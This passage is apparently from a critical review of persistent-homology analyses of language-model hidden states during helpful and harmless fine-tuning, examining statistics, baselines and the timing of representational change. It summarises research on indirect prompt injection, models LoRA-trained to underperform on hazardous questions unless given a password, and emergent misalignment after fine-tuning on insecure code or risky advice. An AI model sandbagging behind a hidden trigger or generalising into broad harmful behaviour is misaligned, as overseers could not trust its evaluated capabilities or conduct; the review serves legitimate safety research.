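The matching $\eta$ may also send a point to the nearest place on the diagonal, which amounts to removing that feature. A bar of length $\ell$ corresponds to a point $\ell/\sqrt{2}$ from the diagonal. For the square and the rectangle, matching the two loops to each other gives 1.29, and sending both to the diagonal gives $\sqrt{0.293^2 + 0.167^2}$, or about 0.34. The distance is the smaller of the two values.

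Malhotra and colleagues compute this distance between the H1 diagrams of consecutive checkpoints and call it topological velocity. The result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, as the square example shows. If the square stretches in one jump, the best matching treats the old loop as vanishing and a new one as appearing, and the distance is 0.34. If it stretches in ten small steps, the best matching pairs the loop with itself each time, and the ten distances add up to about 1.3. Velocities from checkpoints 5 steps apart therefore can't be compared directly with those from checkpoints 50 steps apart, even after dividing by the number of steps.

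It is also unclear which distance the study used. Malhotra and colleagues report order-2 distances from an open-source library called persim. But the library's standard Wasserstein function, written by Tralie, adds up the matching distances without squaring them, which makes it an order-1 distance. For the square and the rectangle, it gives 0.46. Order 1 gives much more weight than order 2 to large numbers of tiny changes. If 200 loops each shift by 0.01, they contribute 2.0 at order 1 and only 0.14 at order 2, whereas a single loop that shifts by 0.2 contributes 0.2 at either order. Unless the researchers adapted the function, small shifts in short-lived loops may account for a good part of their velocities.

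For the rest of their analysis, they summarize each barcode with 41 numbers, following *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026). The original version starts from five quantities: the death of each component (H0), and the birth, death, length and birth-to-death ratio of each loop (H1). It takes seven statistics of each (mean, minimum, maximum, median, two quartiles and standard deviation), which makes 35 numbers. The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, computed separately for H0 and H1. In total, 10 numbers describe H0 and 31 describe H1.

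Malhotra and colleagues say they use the same 41 measures, but their appendix describes 19 for H0, 21 for H1 and one joint measure, the ratio of H1 bars to H0 bars. The two lists can't be identical, since theirs includes, for example, measures of how much longer the longest bar is than the next longest.

The 41 numbers also provide far fewer than 41 separate pieces of evidence. A cloud of 160 distinct points always has 159 finite H0 bars, so at that sample size the joint ratio adds no information beyond the number of loops. Fay and colleagues discarded every number that correlated above 0.5 with one they had already kept, which left four to nine in each layer of Mistral 7B they examined.

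### Earlier topological work on language models

*The Topological BERT* (2022) credits Zhu with the first use of persistent homology in language processing, in 2013. Zhu applied it to writing by children and adolescents, without a neural network. Later researchers applied it to models' internals. *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2021) used barcodes of BERT's attention patterns to recognise machine-written text, and cites earlier work that added topological terms to the training loss, mostly for images.

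In *BERTops*, Chauhan and Kaul (2022) were, to their knowledge, the first to score BERT's hidden states using persistent homology. They fine-tuned BERT on ten text-classification datasets, took the final-layer states for each class and computed a score that grows with the length of the H0 and H1 bars. Compact classes should have short bars and be easier to classify, and the score did correlate negatively with test accuracy, at −0.515. Two ordinary measures of cluster quality reached −0.442. With ten datasets, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these correlations is significant, and the gap between −0.515 and −0.442 is well within chance. The paper nonetheless presents the result as an advantage for topology.

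Other studies tracked how shape changes during training or across layers. In *Hidden Holes*, Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024) treated the tokens of a sentence as a cloud of points and counted its holes after each pass through the training data. In LSTMs, an older kind of language model, the hidden states developed more holes as the model improved, while the input embeddings lost theirs. GPT-type transformers had simpler shapes than LSTMs.

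In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) instead measured how long a hole survives across layers. They connected each prompt to its nearest neighbours in every layer and followed the holes through the network, a technique called zigzag persistence. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia, neighbours changed quickly in the early layers, stayed together through the middle ones and changed again near the output. Because zigzag persistence compares the same prompts in neighbouring layers, it keeps track of which prompt is where. The diagrams in *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) also do this, and they match regions of BERT's representations at two points during fine-tuning.

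Fay and colleagues applied persistent homology to a safety problem in six instruction-tuned models from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment compared clean prompts with prompts that contained a hidden instruction in a retrieved document, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The clouds of last-token states from the poisoned prompts had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. Components also merged at larger distances, so the points lay further apart. The paper calls this pattern "topological compression", although only the variety of features shrinks, not the cloud itself.

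A simple classifier separated clean from poisoned barcodes perfectly in every model. This result is less impressive because each barcode came from 4,096 prompts. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, hard to see in single prompts, is more than six standard errors in an average over that many. Classifying one hidden state at a time is much harder, yet the best linear classifiers still reached at least 99.5% in all five layers tested in Mistral 7B. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods separate the two groups well, but they want to use the barcodes to explain how the groups differ.

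The pattern was fairly consistent across models. Components merged later for poisoned prompts in all six. The other two signs had exceptions. There was a reversal in the last layer of Phi-3-mini and of Mixtral, and the number of loops showed no clear trend in Llama 3 70B.

A second experiment used LoRA to train Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. The results were less consistent than in the first experiment. When Llama was underperforming, loops formed later at all five layers. In Mistral, they formed later only at the two earliest of the five layers, and the pattern then reversed. Both experiments compare two sets of prompts within one model, not a model before and after fine-tuning, so they give little reason to expect any particular change during training for helpfulness or harmlessness.

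### When a loop means something

The most convincing use of H1 comes from a task where researchers knew in advance that there should be a loop. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo a prime, such as 197. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so 196 + 1 gives 0. These networks "grok", meaning they first memorise the training examples and then, thousands of steps later, quite suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly.

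The embedding vectors of the 197 numbers form a cloud of 197 points. The longest H1 bar stayed at about 0.08 while the transformer was only memorising, then jumped to between 0.20 and 0.25 when the transformer began to generalise. A Fourier analysis of the same embeddings found that they had concentrated on a few frequencies, as expected for points on a circle. Estimates of local intrinsic dimension fell at the same time, from over 20 to about 5.

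Tang and colleagues then shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformer still generalised and the long loop still appeared. With 20% or more shuffled, it failed to generalise and the loop disappeared. This is good evidence that the loop is part of the solution rather than a by-product of long training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with no such circular structure, the topological changes were diffuse and hard to interpret.

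Large language models also contain real loops. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) describe how the calendar months form a circle. They attribute the circle to the training text, where the time between two months alone determines how often they occur together.

Nobody has suggested a comparable circle for 250 harmful requests. Fay and colleagues say they don't try to interpret the loops they find, and Malhotra and colleagues don't either. (Anthea Monod of Imperial College London co-authored both papers and the grokking study, so their agreement on the method's value isn't independent.) Without an interpretation, the loops' value as evidence depends on whether they reflect structure in the data at all.

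### Loops made of noise

Damrich and colleagues tested persistent homology on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, with random noise of standard deviation 0.25 added to every coordinate. The noise adds up over the dimensions, so two points that start at the same place on the circle end up about $0.25 \times \sqrt{2 \times 50} = 2.5$ apart, which is more than the circle's diameter of 2. Persistent homology could no longer distinguish the true loop from spurious ones. Standard plotting methods still showed the circle because they rely on each point's nearest neighbours, which the noise had not scrambled.

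Damrich and colleagues therefore recommend replacing straight-line distance with a distance along the network of nearest neighbours. One version measures how long a random walker takes to get from one point to another and back. It recovered the circle and the cell-division cycle in gene-activity data. *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves that diagrams become unreliable when the number of points stays fixed and the number of noisy dimensions grows. Hiraoka and colleagues limit this problem by projecting the data onto its main principal axes and rescaling it before computing the diagrams. Damrich and colleagues object that the analyst has to know how many axes the true shape needs, and Hiraoka and colleagues show that noise still largely determines the projected points.

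Malhotra and colleagues used ordinary Euclidean distance on samples of 160 points in a thousand dimensions or more. The problem should be milder here than in the proofs, which assume noise in every coordinate, because a hidden state contains no measurement error and most of its variance lies in a few directions. But incidental differences in topic and wording among 250 prompts can act like noise when the question is about help or harm. A few very large coordinates can also dominate Euclidean distances, and therefore the barcode.

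As a check, the researchers generated Gaussian clouds, which have no structure, with the same number of points and dimensions as their own clouds. The Gaussian clouds had about 238 loops each and an H0 persistence entropy of about 5.07.

Both numbers follow from how distances behave in high dimensions. With a variance of 1 in each of Gemma's 1,152 dimensions, two random points lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 1152} = 48$ apart, and nearly all distances fall between 45 and 51. As $\varepsilon$ passes through that narrow range, the 12,720 possible edges among 160 points appear in practically random order. Some close a loop before the edges needed to fill it with triangles appear, which produces hundreds of short-lived loops.

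A cloud of 160 points has 159 finite H0 bars, and their entropy is highest when they are all equally long, at $\ln 159$, or about 5.07. In the Gaussian cloud, the components all merge at almost the same distance, so the entropy is close to this maximum.

Malhotra and colleagues report that the entropies of their fine-tuned models were close to this value. Near the maximum, entropy changes little when the bars differ in length. If the lengths vary by 20%, it falls by only about 0.02. We can therefore hardly tell from an entropy close to 5.07 alone whether the hidden states have structure or form a structureless cloud.

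Malhotra and colleagues accept this, but argue that the information lies in the way many statistics change together over training, not in any single one. This argument has some merit, because the number of points and dimensions stays the same throughout, and a constant background of spurious loops can't by itself produce a trend. But the 41 statistics overlap heavily, and the researchers still base one of their main findings, a contrast between the base models and Phi-3, on H0 entropy alone.

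### Topological and geometric change over time

A topological score can also largely duplicate a familiar statistic. An earlier measure called neural persistence applied the same mathematics to a network's weights. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) shows that in most cases it rises and falls with the variance of the weights, which is much easier to compute.

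Malhotra and colleagues plotted H1 velocity against the rates of change of centroid drift, total variance and mean pairwise distance for the same clouds. All of them peaked early in training. When Gemma was trained on the harmless data, with a checkpoint every five steps, centroid drift and variance had returned to baseline by about step 35, while H1 velocity stayed elevated. Phi-3 showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the representations keep reorganising in ways that the cloud's centre, scale and spread don't capture.

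H1 velocity clearly isn't a copy of those three statistics, but it is less certain that the later movement is reorganisation. Suppose that after the early peak each of the 250 hidden states keeps moving by 1 unit per checkpoint, but in unrelated directions. The movements mostly cancel in the average, so the centroid shifts by only about $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 0.06 units. Variance and mean pairwise distance also change little, because some pairs move apart while others move closer. But every loop that shifts adds a positive amount to the Wasserstein distance, and there may be hundreds of spurious loops. The plots also scale each curve separately, so this steady background would look like a velocity that stays elevated.

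One could separate the two explanations with a baseline that moves every state by the distance it actually moved, but in a random direction, and measures the resulting H1 velocity. Malhotra and colleagues give a Gaussian baseline for single clouds but none for the velocity. Their three comparison statistics are also the ones in which uncoordinated movement is most likely to cancel out. The average distance that each prompt's state moved, $\|h_i' - h_i\|$, or CKA would have been a harder test. If either also stayed elevated after step 35, an ordinary measure would have detected the same late movement without topology.

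## Does most of the change happen early in training?

Malhotra and colleagues show clearly that the hidden states of their four models rearranged fastest during the first few hundred training examples. They conclude that most of the topological change happened in the earliest stages of fine-tuning, but this doesn't follow from the speed alone, because slow movement over hundreds of later steps can add up to more than a short burst.

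### A peak in the first 20 steps

The full training runs can't show a short burst of change, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 50 steps for TinyLlama and Gemma and every 100 steps for Phi-3 and Mistral. So they also ran a denser analysis, saving a checkpoint every 5 steps up to step 50. Counting the starting model, this gives 11 checkpoints per run and 10 values of H1 velocity, which is the distance between the loop diagrams of consecutive checkpoints.

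All runs used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a LoRA scaling factor of $\alpha = 16$ and texts of at most 256 tokens. To see how much the results depend on the choice of prompts, the researchers drew 64 random subsamples of 160 prompts from each cloud of 250 and computed a barcode for each subsample. Any two subsamples share about 102 prompts on average, so they are far from independent. When the researchers treated them as independent, modest differences looked highly significant. For their main results, they averaged the 64 barcode summaries and counted each cloud as one observation.

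H1 velocity peaked at these steps:

| Model | Helpful data | Harmless data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (base) | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-3-mini (instruction-tuned) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 5 | 10 | 5 |

With 32 examples per step, the peak came after 480 to 640 examples in Gemma, about a fifth of its 3,000 training examples. In the two larger models, Phi-3 and Mistral, it came after 160 to 320 examples, about 3–5% of their 6,000. TinyLlama, a base model like Gemma, also peaked later than the two larger models.

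Malhotra and colleagues report that velocity rises, peaks and then decays in every model. But in four of the nine runs in the table, velocity was highest in the first interval measured, between the starting model and step 5. Any rise in those runs lasted less than five steps, and detecting it would require a checkpoint at every step.

The early peak recurred when the researchers trained TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral with three random seeds for each kind of data. Changing the seed changed both the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the examples, yet each model's velocity curves were nearly the same across seeds and kinds of data. The researchers didn't repeat the Phi-3 runs with different seeds, so the difference between its peaks at steps 5 and 10 may be due to chance.

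### What the shuffled checkpoints rule out

To measure how strongly the movement is concentrated at the start, Malhotra and colleagues define

$$C = \frac{\sum_{t \le T/3} v_t}{\sum_t v_t}$$

where $v_t$ is the velocity at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. $C$ is the share of all movement that falls in the first third. For comparison, they put the checkpoints in random order, recomputed the distances between the new neighbours and calculated $C$ again, 2,000 times over. If the order made no difference, every interval would on average contain the same share of the movement, and $C$ would be about a third.

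In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data, $C$ was significantly higher in the true order than in shuffled ones. The exception was Gemma's helpful run. The p-values were about 0.001 for Mistral, 0.002–0.003 for TinyLlama, 0.008–0.010 for Phi-3 and 0.024–0.12 for Gemma. But $C$ can be significant without exceeding one half, so the test doesn't establish that most of the movement came early.

The test rules out movement at a constant speed, but a process that only slows down would also pass it. Suppose the cloud's shape moves in a straight line towards its final state and covers half of the remaining distance every five steps. The first three of ten intervals then contain 88% of the movement. A shuffled order almost never matches this unless the three earliest checkpoints are among its first four, which happens in about 2.4% of shuffles. The process would therefore be significant at the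 5% level, although its speed never rises and it has no separate phases. The evidence for a distinct peak in Gemma is therefore the velocity curve and its repetition across seeds, not $C$.

$C$ seems to compare roughly the first 15 training steps with the rest of the first 50, and to leave out everything after step 50. The paper defines it over the first third of "training", which is easy to misread as the full 400-step run. Mistral's p-value can't come from that run, which has only five checkpoints, counting the start. Five checkpoints have 120 possible orders, so the true order alone would turn up in about 0.8% of shuffles, and p could not be as low as 0.001. The figure captions also suggest that $C$ comes from the dense runs.

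The shorter window, a third of 50 steps, ends at step 16.7. Two of Gemma's three peaks, at step 20, would fall outside it, yet the paper places Gemma's peak in the first third. Rounding the window up to four of the ten intervals would remove the conflict. The paper also reports that $C$ exceeded the shuffled baseline in all nine of Gemma's runs across seeds and data conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.12 for the original helpful run. Perhaps "exceeds" there only means that $C$ was higher than in the average shuffle.

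### How much movement follows the peak

The share of the total change that happens in the first 50 steps depends on the velocity afterward. Suppose the ten velocities up to step 50 add up to five times the peak velocity. A 300-step run has another 50 five-step intervals. If the velocity stays at 5% of the peak during those intervals, they add 2.5 times the peak velocity, so two thirds of the movement falls in the first 50 steps. If it stays at 20%, they add 10 times the peak velocity, and the early share is one third.

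It isn't clear which of these is closer to the truth. Malhotra and colleagues describe "rapid stabilization" after the peak, but H1 velocity stayed elevated late in the dense runs. Some of this later velocity may come from sampling rather than training. If the researchers drew new subsamples of prompts at each checkpoint, neighbouring diagrams would differ even if the model had stopped changing.

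Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect representations to keep changing late in fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, they pretrained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. In one version, the grammar could expand each symbol in six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the models on strings that used only three of the six. The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted expansions, but they could still interpret them. Replacing a kept expansion in the context with a deleted one barely changed the hidden state used for the next prediction. The hidden states for kept and deleted expansions diverged only after orders of magnitude more steps.

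Luo and colleagues attribute the slow change to noise in the weight updates. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that makes each update to a weight roughly as large as the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. After $t$ updates, a weight has moved by about $\eta t$ if the updates all have the same sign, but by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their signs are random. At a tenth of the learning rate, the weight therefore needs 10 times as many updates to move a given distance if the signs are the same, and 100 times as many if they are random.

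The researchers tried three learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The models' output changed at the pace expected from a steady push, while the representations deteriorated at the pace expected from a random walk. The researchers also altered the loss so that a token stopped affecting training once the model gave it a low enough probability. The use of deleted expansions then stopped falling, but the representations deteriorated just as before. This is fairly strong evidence that the slow change doesn't come from continued pressure on the output.

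A similar transition from steady movement in one direction to a random walk could explain the curves that Malhotra and colleagues found. At first, successive batches push the model towards the style of the HH-RLHF answers. Once the model has learned that style, the updates mostly reflect chance differences between batches. Velocity would then fall, but not to zero, because each step of a random walk still moves the model, even when the steps add up to little net change.

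Even a pure random walk seems to change mostly at the start if researchers measure distance from the starting model instead of velocity. That distance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, so the walk typically covers 58% of its final distance in the first third of the steps. Early drift from the starting model alone therefore does not show that there was a special early phase. Measuring velocity between equally spaced checkpoints avoids this problem.

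The late deterioration that Luo and colleagues found can be consistent with an early burst of change, because they measured whether two inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states within the same model. If fine-tuning moves both states together, they remain similar, even though the whole cloud of hidden states may move far.

They saw the same two speeds in an 8-layer transformer that they pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model largely stopped producing French well before step 100, but its ability to represent French sentences deteriorated only after about step 100. Chopra also found late change in Gemma 3 1B. He encoded its hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary of features, and the encoded states were still moving away from their starting values between steps 400 and 2,000.

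### What could produce the peak

The learning-rate schedule can shape a velocity curve regardless of what the model is learning. Many training runs raise the learning rate from near zero at the start (warm-up) and gradually lower it later (decay). Malhotra and colleagues give the learning rate but don't mention warm-up or decay.

Learning-rate decay is unlikely to explain the fall in velocity, because the dense runs used the same schedule as the full runs. If the rate declined linearly to zero over 300 steps, it would be only 12% lower at step 35, when Gemma's centroid drift had already returned to baseline. A warm-up of 10 or 20 steps could well explain the rise in Gemma, but not why Phi-3 and Mistral peaked sooner, unless their warm-up was shorter.

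The burst had nearly the same shape whichever data the model trained on, so it probably reflects something the helpful and harmless examples share. All are dialogues with the same layout and an assistant that writes in a similar style, and a base model has to learn both. Phi-3 could already hold a conversation and still went through a burst, so unfamiliarity with dialogue can't be the whole explanation, but the particular style of HH-RLHF may have been new to it.

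Malhotra and colleagues also report that larger models peak earlier, but four models are too few to establish this. TinyLlama and Gemma are almost the same size, and the peaks of Phi-3 and Mistral are indistinguishable with checkpoints five steps apart, so the trend is only a difference between two small models and two larger ones. That difference may not be due to size, because the larger models also trained on twice as many examples, all four models come from different families, and Phi-3 is instruction-tuned.

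The learning rate is another possible explanation. All four models were trained at the same rate, although developers usually choose lower rates for larger models. If a steady push causes the burst, the scaling Luo and colleagues found implies that halving the learning rate would move Gemma's peak from step 20 to about step 40. Mistral could then peak earlier because $2 \times 10^{-4}$ is a high rate for a model of its size. Researchers could separate the two effects by training several sizes of one model family, each at several learning rates.

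### Sudden changes in emergent misalignment

Some striking reports of sudden change during fine-tuning concern emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Turner and colleagues (2025) described a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime in a model with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same transition in *An Emergent Mirage* and could not link it to behaviour.

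They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. They saved the adapter every five steps and measured how sharply its path through weight space turned, using the cosine between $v_{t-5} - v_t$ and $v_{t+5} - v_t$, where $v_t$ is the adapter's vector at step $t$. The cosine is −1 when the path is straight and +1 when it doubles back. To test behaviour, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers.

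The path turned sharply near step 200 of the opening phase, but not at any comparable point in the later phases. The share of misaligned answers didn't change at the turn. It had already jumped soon after the training on risky advice began. This comparison is weakened because Rao and colleagues set the turn in a rank-1 adapter against misalignment scores from a rank-32 adapter. However, the gradients in a rank-32 run also spiked near step 200, so the difference in rank may not matter much.

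The same experiments show that a superficial feature of the data can cause a rapid change. Five training steps on safe advice (40 examples) seemed to undo most of the misalignment. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared. The early burst of change in hidden states could have a similar cause, such as the typical length of the answers in HH-RLHF.

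Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment from insecure code came late in training. They trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. With batches of 128, one pass through the data took about 40 steps. They tested checkpoints during training by having the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10.

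Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, the last checkpoint without a significant difference from the secure-code model came between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, misalignment appeared in all 12 models, after they had learned only 38.6% of the task on average. Many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so bad medical advice is much closer to them in subject than insecure code is.

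A difference that grows steadily from step 1 only becomes significant once it is large enough to detect with 720 completions per model, and a larger test would detect it sooner. A delay before the first significant difference therefore doesn't prove that the onset was sudden. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, however, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew steeply, which looks more like a real delay.

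Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch also found in 2025 that alignment degrades last, after changes in style and persona have peaked, and that this degradation makes up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour. If helpful and harmless training follows the same order, an early burst of change would mostly reflect style, and the changes most relevant to safety could come later and be much smaller.

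Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on what researchers plot it against. In most of the runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment increased logarithmically as the training loss fell. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off, so a smooth relationship between misalignment and loss can look like a jump when misalignment is plotted against training steps.

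How abrupt the change looks also depends on the prompt. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports measurements of SmolLM-360M after each of 50 steps of full fine-tuning. For one test sentence, the signal barely moved for nine steps and then jumped, although every step had shifted the gap between the logits by about 0.01. For another, it rose continuously from the first step. A peak in the velocity of a 250-prompt cloud could therefore come from one coordinated change or from many separate changes at slightly different steps.

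### When "early" is later than "late"

These studies measure time in different ways, and the order of events depends on which one we choose:

| Event | Training step | Examples seen | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 velocity peaks in Phi-3 and Mistral | 5–10 | 160–320 | 1–3% |
| H1 velocity peaks in Gemma | 15–20 | 480–640 | 5–7% |
| Adapter's path turns in Qwen2.5-14B | about 200 | about 1,600 | just over a quarter of the opening phase |
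| Last checkpoint before misalignment from insecure code | 8–36 | 1,024–4,608 | 20–90% |

Schreiber and Goldstein call misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 late because the model had already learned nearly all of the coding task when it appeared, even though this was soon after step 8. Gemma's "early" peak came at step 20. The order reverses if training is measured in examples, because DeepSeek had seen 1,024 by step 8 and Gemma only 640 by step 20. Neither measure accounts for differences in learning rate, which can change the timing just as much.

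Plotting H1 velocity alongside the training loss would make the peak easier to interpret. If velocity peaks while the loss is falling fastest, the peak probably just reflects the model adapting to a new kind of text. A peak after the loss has levelled off, like the late loop in the grokking experiments, would be better evidence of a separate reorganisation.

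## Do helpful, harmless and mixed data leave different traces?

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that helpful, harmless and mixed data change a model's hidden states in "distinguishable" ways. The final hidden states did differ somewhat, but only one run per kind of data finished training, so chance differences between runs could explain the gaps. Studies of more sharply contrasting datasets give better evidence that the kind of data matters, and they suggest that the most important factor is the kind of answer the model learns to give.

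### Where the three runs ended

Malhotra and colleagues represented each run's overall change in the 41 barcode statistics as a vector, called its displacement, and compared pairs of runs by the cosine between their displacements. The median cosines ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, so the three kinds of data changed the statistics in similar directions. Harmless data generally produced the longest displacement. The researchers conclude that the runs differ mainly in the length of their displacements.

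This is partly right. A cosine of 0.79 is an angle of 38 degrees, and two displacements of equal length at that angle end 0.65 lengths apart, so the directions differ noticeably too. The high cosines are also less remarkable because the 41 statistics overlap so much. Two random directions in 41 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.16 in absolute value, but if only four statistics vary independently, the typical value is 0.5. We would expect some agreement anyway, since all three runs started from the same model and learned the same style of dialogue.

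A few H1 statistics account for most of the difference between the runs. The researchers measure this difference with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples. For the two Gemma runs that differed most, g had an absolute value of about 1 to 2. That would be a large effect in many fields, but its meaning here depends on what the groups contain. The study has one run per kind of data, one layer and one set of prompts, so the only repeated measurements are the run's checkpoints, of which Gemma has seven. If the groups are these checkpoints, g compares the gap between two runs with the variation among checkpoints within each run, and it can't show whether a second pair of runs would differ in the same way.

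Picking the largest values of g also inflates them. If two groups of seven independent measurements come from the same distribution and we calculate g for ten unrelated statistics, the largest g will average about 1 in absolute value.

For all 41 statistics together, the researchers use the energy distance, which compares the typical distance between the groups with the typical distances within them:

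$$\text{energy distance} = \sqrt{2D_{AB} - D_{AA} - D_{BB}}$$

Here $D_{AB}$ is the average distance from a point in one group to a point in the other, and $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ are the average distances within each group. In its standard form, energy distance can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two samples are identical. Even two groups of seven points from the same distribution have an average squared energy distance of two sevenths of the typical distance between points. The positive values that the researchers report in every model are therefore no evidence of a real difference. The researchers also describe these values as modest, with wide confidence intervals.

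### One run per kind of data

The study also includes a proper significance test. It adds up the squared distances between the three conditions at every checkpoint $t$:

$$U = \sum_t \left(\|\bar{z}_H - \bar{z}_M\|^2 + \|\bar{z}_H - \bar{z}_S\|^2 + \|\bar{z}_S - \bar{z}_M\|^2\right)$$

Here $\bar{z}_H$, $\bar{z}_S$ and $\bar{z}_M$ are the average barcode statistics for the helpful, harmless and mixed conditions. A permutation test shuffles the condition labels among the runs and counts how often $U$ is at least as large as with the true labels. With one run per condition, shuffling only reorders the three terms, so $U$ never changes and the test is undefined.

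Malhotra and colleagues recognised this and also applied the test to their runs with three seeds per condition, but these runs cover only the first 50 steps.

| Model | $U$, one run per condition | Energy distance | $U$, three seeds, first 50 steps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2.33 | 0.31–0.55 | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 73.7 | 1.02–1.35 | 23.6 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3-mini | 12.0 | not given | no extra seeds | – |
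| Mistral-7B | 0.44 | not given | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The three p-values provide no evidence that the choice of data matters during the early burst. They are also suspiciously high. If the labels were meaningless and the runs independent, all three would be 0.92 or higher in only about one in 2,000 such studies.

The seeds may explain this. If every condition used the same three seeds, each condition contains one run per seed, and differences between seeds cancel out in the averages. Random groupings often put two runs with the same seed together, which makes those groups look further apart than the true ones. The test would then be too weak to detect a modest effect of the data. Shuffling labels only among runs with the same seed would avoid this problem, and the 36 distinct groupings it allows mean the p-value could fall as low as 0.03.

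The researchers also say that the separation emerges mainly at the end of training. This seems true for Gemma and TinyLlama, but less clearly so for Mistral. If the single-run values of $U$ come from the full runs and use the same scale, Mistral's value works out to 0.11 per checkpoint after the start, compared with 0.08 in the early window. Averaging over three seeds lowers the early figure, so Mistral's runs may have been no further apart at the end than during the burst.

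### Why more subsamples don't help

As noted earlier, treating the 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 prompts as independent makes modest differences look highly significant.

We can see why by replacing the barcode with a simple average over prompts. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between prompts. The averages of different subsamples vary by only about $0.047\sigma$, because they share so many prompts. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}$, as if the 64 subsamples were independent, gives a standard error of $0.006\sigma$. But there are still only 250 prompts, so the standard error should be $\sigma/\sqrt{250}$, or $0.063\sigma$. The calculation understates the uncertainty by a factor of about 11, and a difference of half a standard error looks like one of more than five. Drawing 6,400 subsamples would make the difference look even more significant without adding any information.

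Malhotra and colleagues avoided this error in their main results by averaging the subsamples. But even a correct standard error for the prompts doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ from the first.

That variation can be large. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, with three seeds each, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Compliance rates typically differed by 5 percentage points between runs that differed only in the seed, and by 26 in the worst case. Someone comparing two datasets with one run each could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of the data.

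The same problem affects a classifier that Malhotra and colleagues trained on the 41 statistics. It could distinguish the runs by step 50 to 100. Nobody has checked whether it could also distinguish two runs on the same data, and subsamples that share prompts would make both tasks easier.

Helpful, harmless and mixed data are therefore known to be distinguishable only in particular runs. We don't yet know whether someone could tell from a new model's hidden states which kind of data it was trained on. Extending the nine seeded runs for each model to the end of training would test this directly.

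### The difference sits at the last token

The contrast between the runs nearly vanished when the researchers pooled the last 16 tokens of each prompt instead of using only the last one. In Phi-3, the number of significant comparisons fell from 12 of 30 to none, and in Mistral it fell from 10 to 1. The study has no pooled results for TinyLlama and Gemma. These counts come from the inflated tests, so the 12 and the 10 are probably too high. But pooling doesn't remove the inflation, so the fall still suggests that the runs differed mainly at the last token.

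Cao and colleagues found something similar in much better replicated experiments. They trained a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original chat model, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated the two groups about as well as before in every version. The chat format adds a few tokens after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. At the last of these, the distance between the groups shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models that had become clearly more compliant. Averaging over the request's tokens would have hidden most of this change, since the separation there never fell by more than a tenth.

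One would expect fine-tuning to have the strongest effect here, because the loss on the first token of the answer acts directly on this hidden state, and on earlier positions only through what they pass to it.

### Are repetitive refusals to blame?

Safety datasets often pair thousands of different harmful prompts with nearly the same refusal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, argue that this repetition distorts a model's hidden states and makes it refuse harmless requests. They compared three safety datasets with general instruction data, using about 100,000 answers from each. One measure was the number of distinct two-token sequences divided by the total number.

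| Answers | Distinct two-token sequences | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.048 | 9.18 |
| Safety part of Tülu 3 | 0.103 | 10.05 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.152 | 11.11 |
| General part of Tülu 3 | 0.205 | 12.05 |
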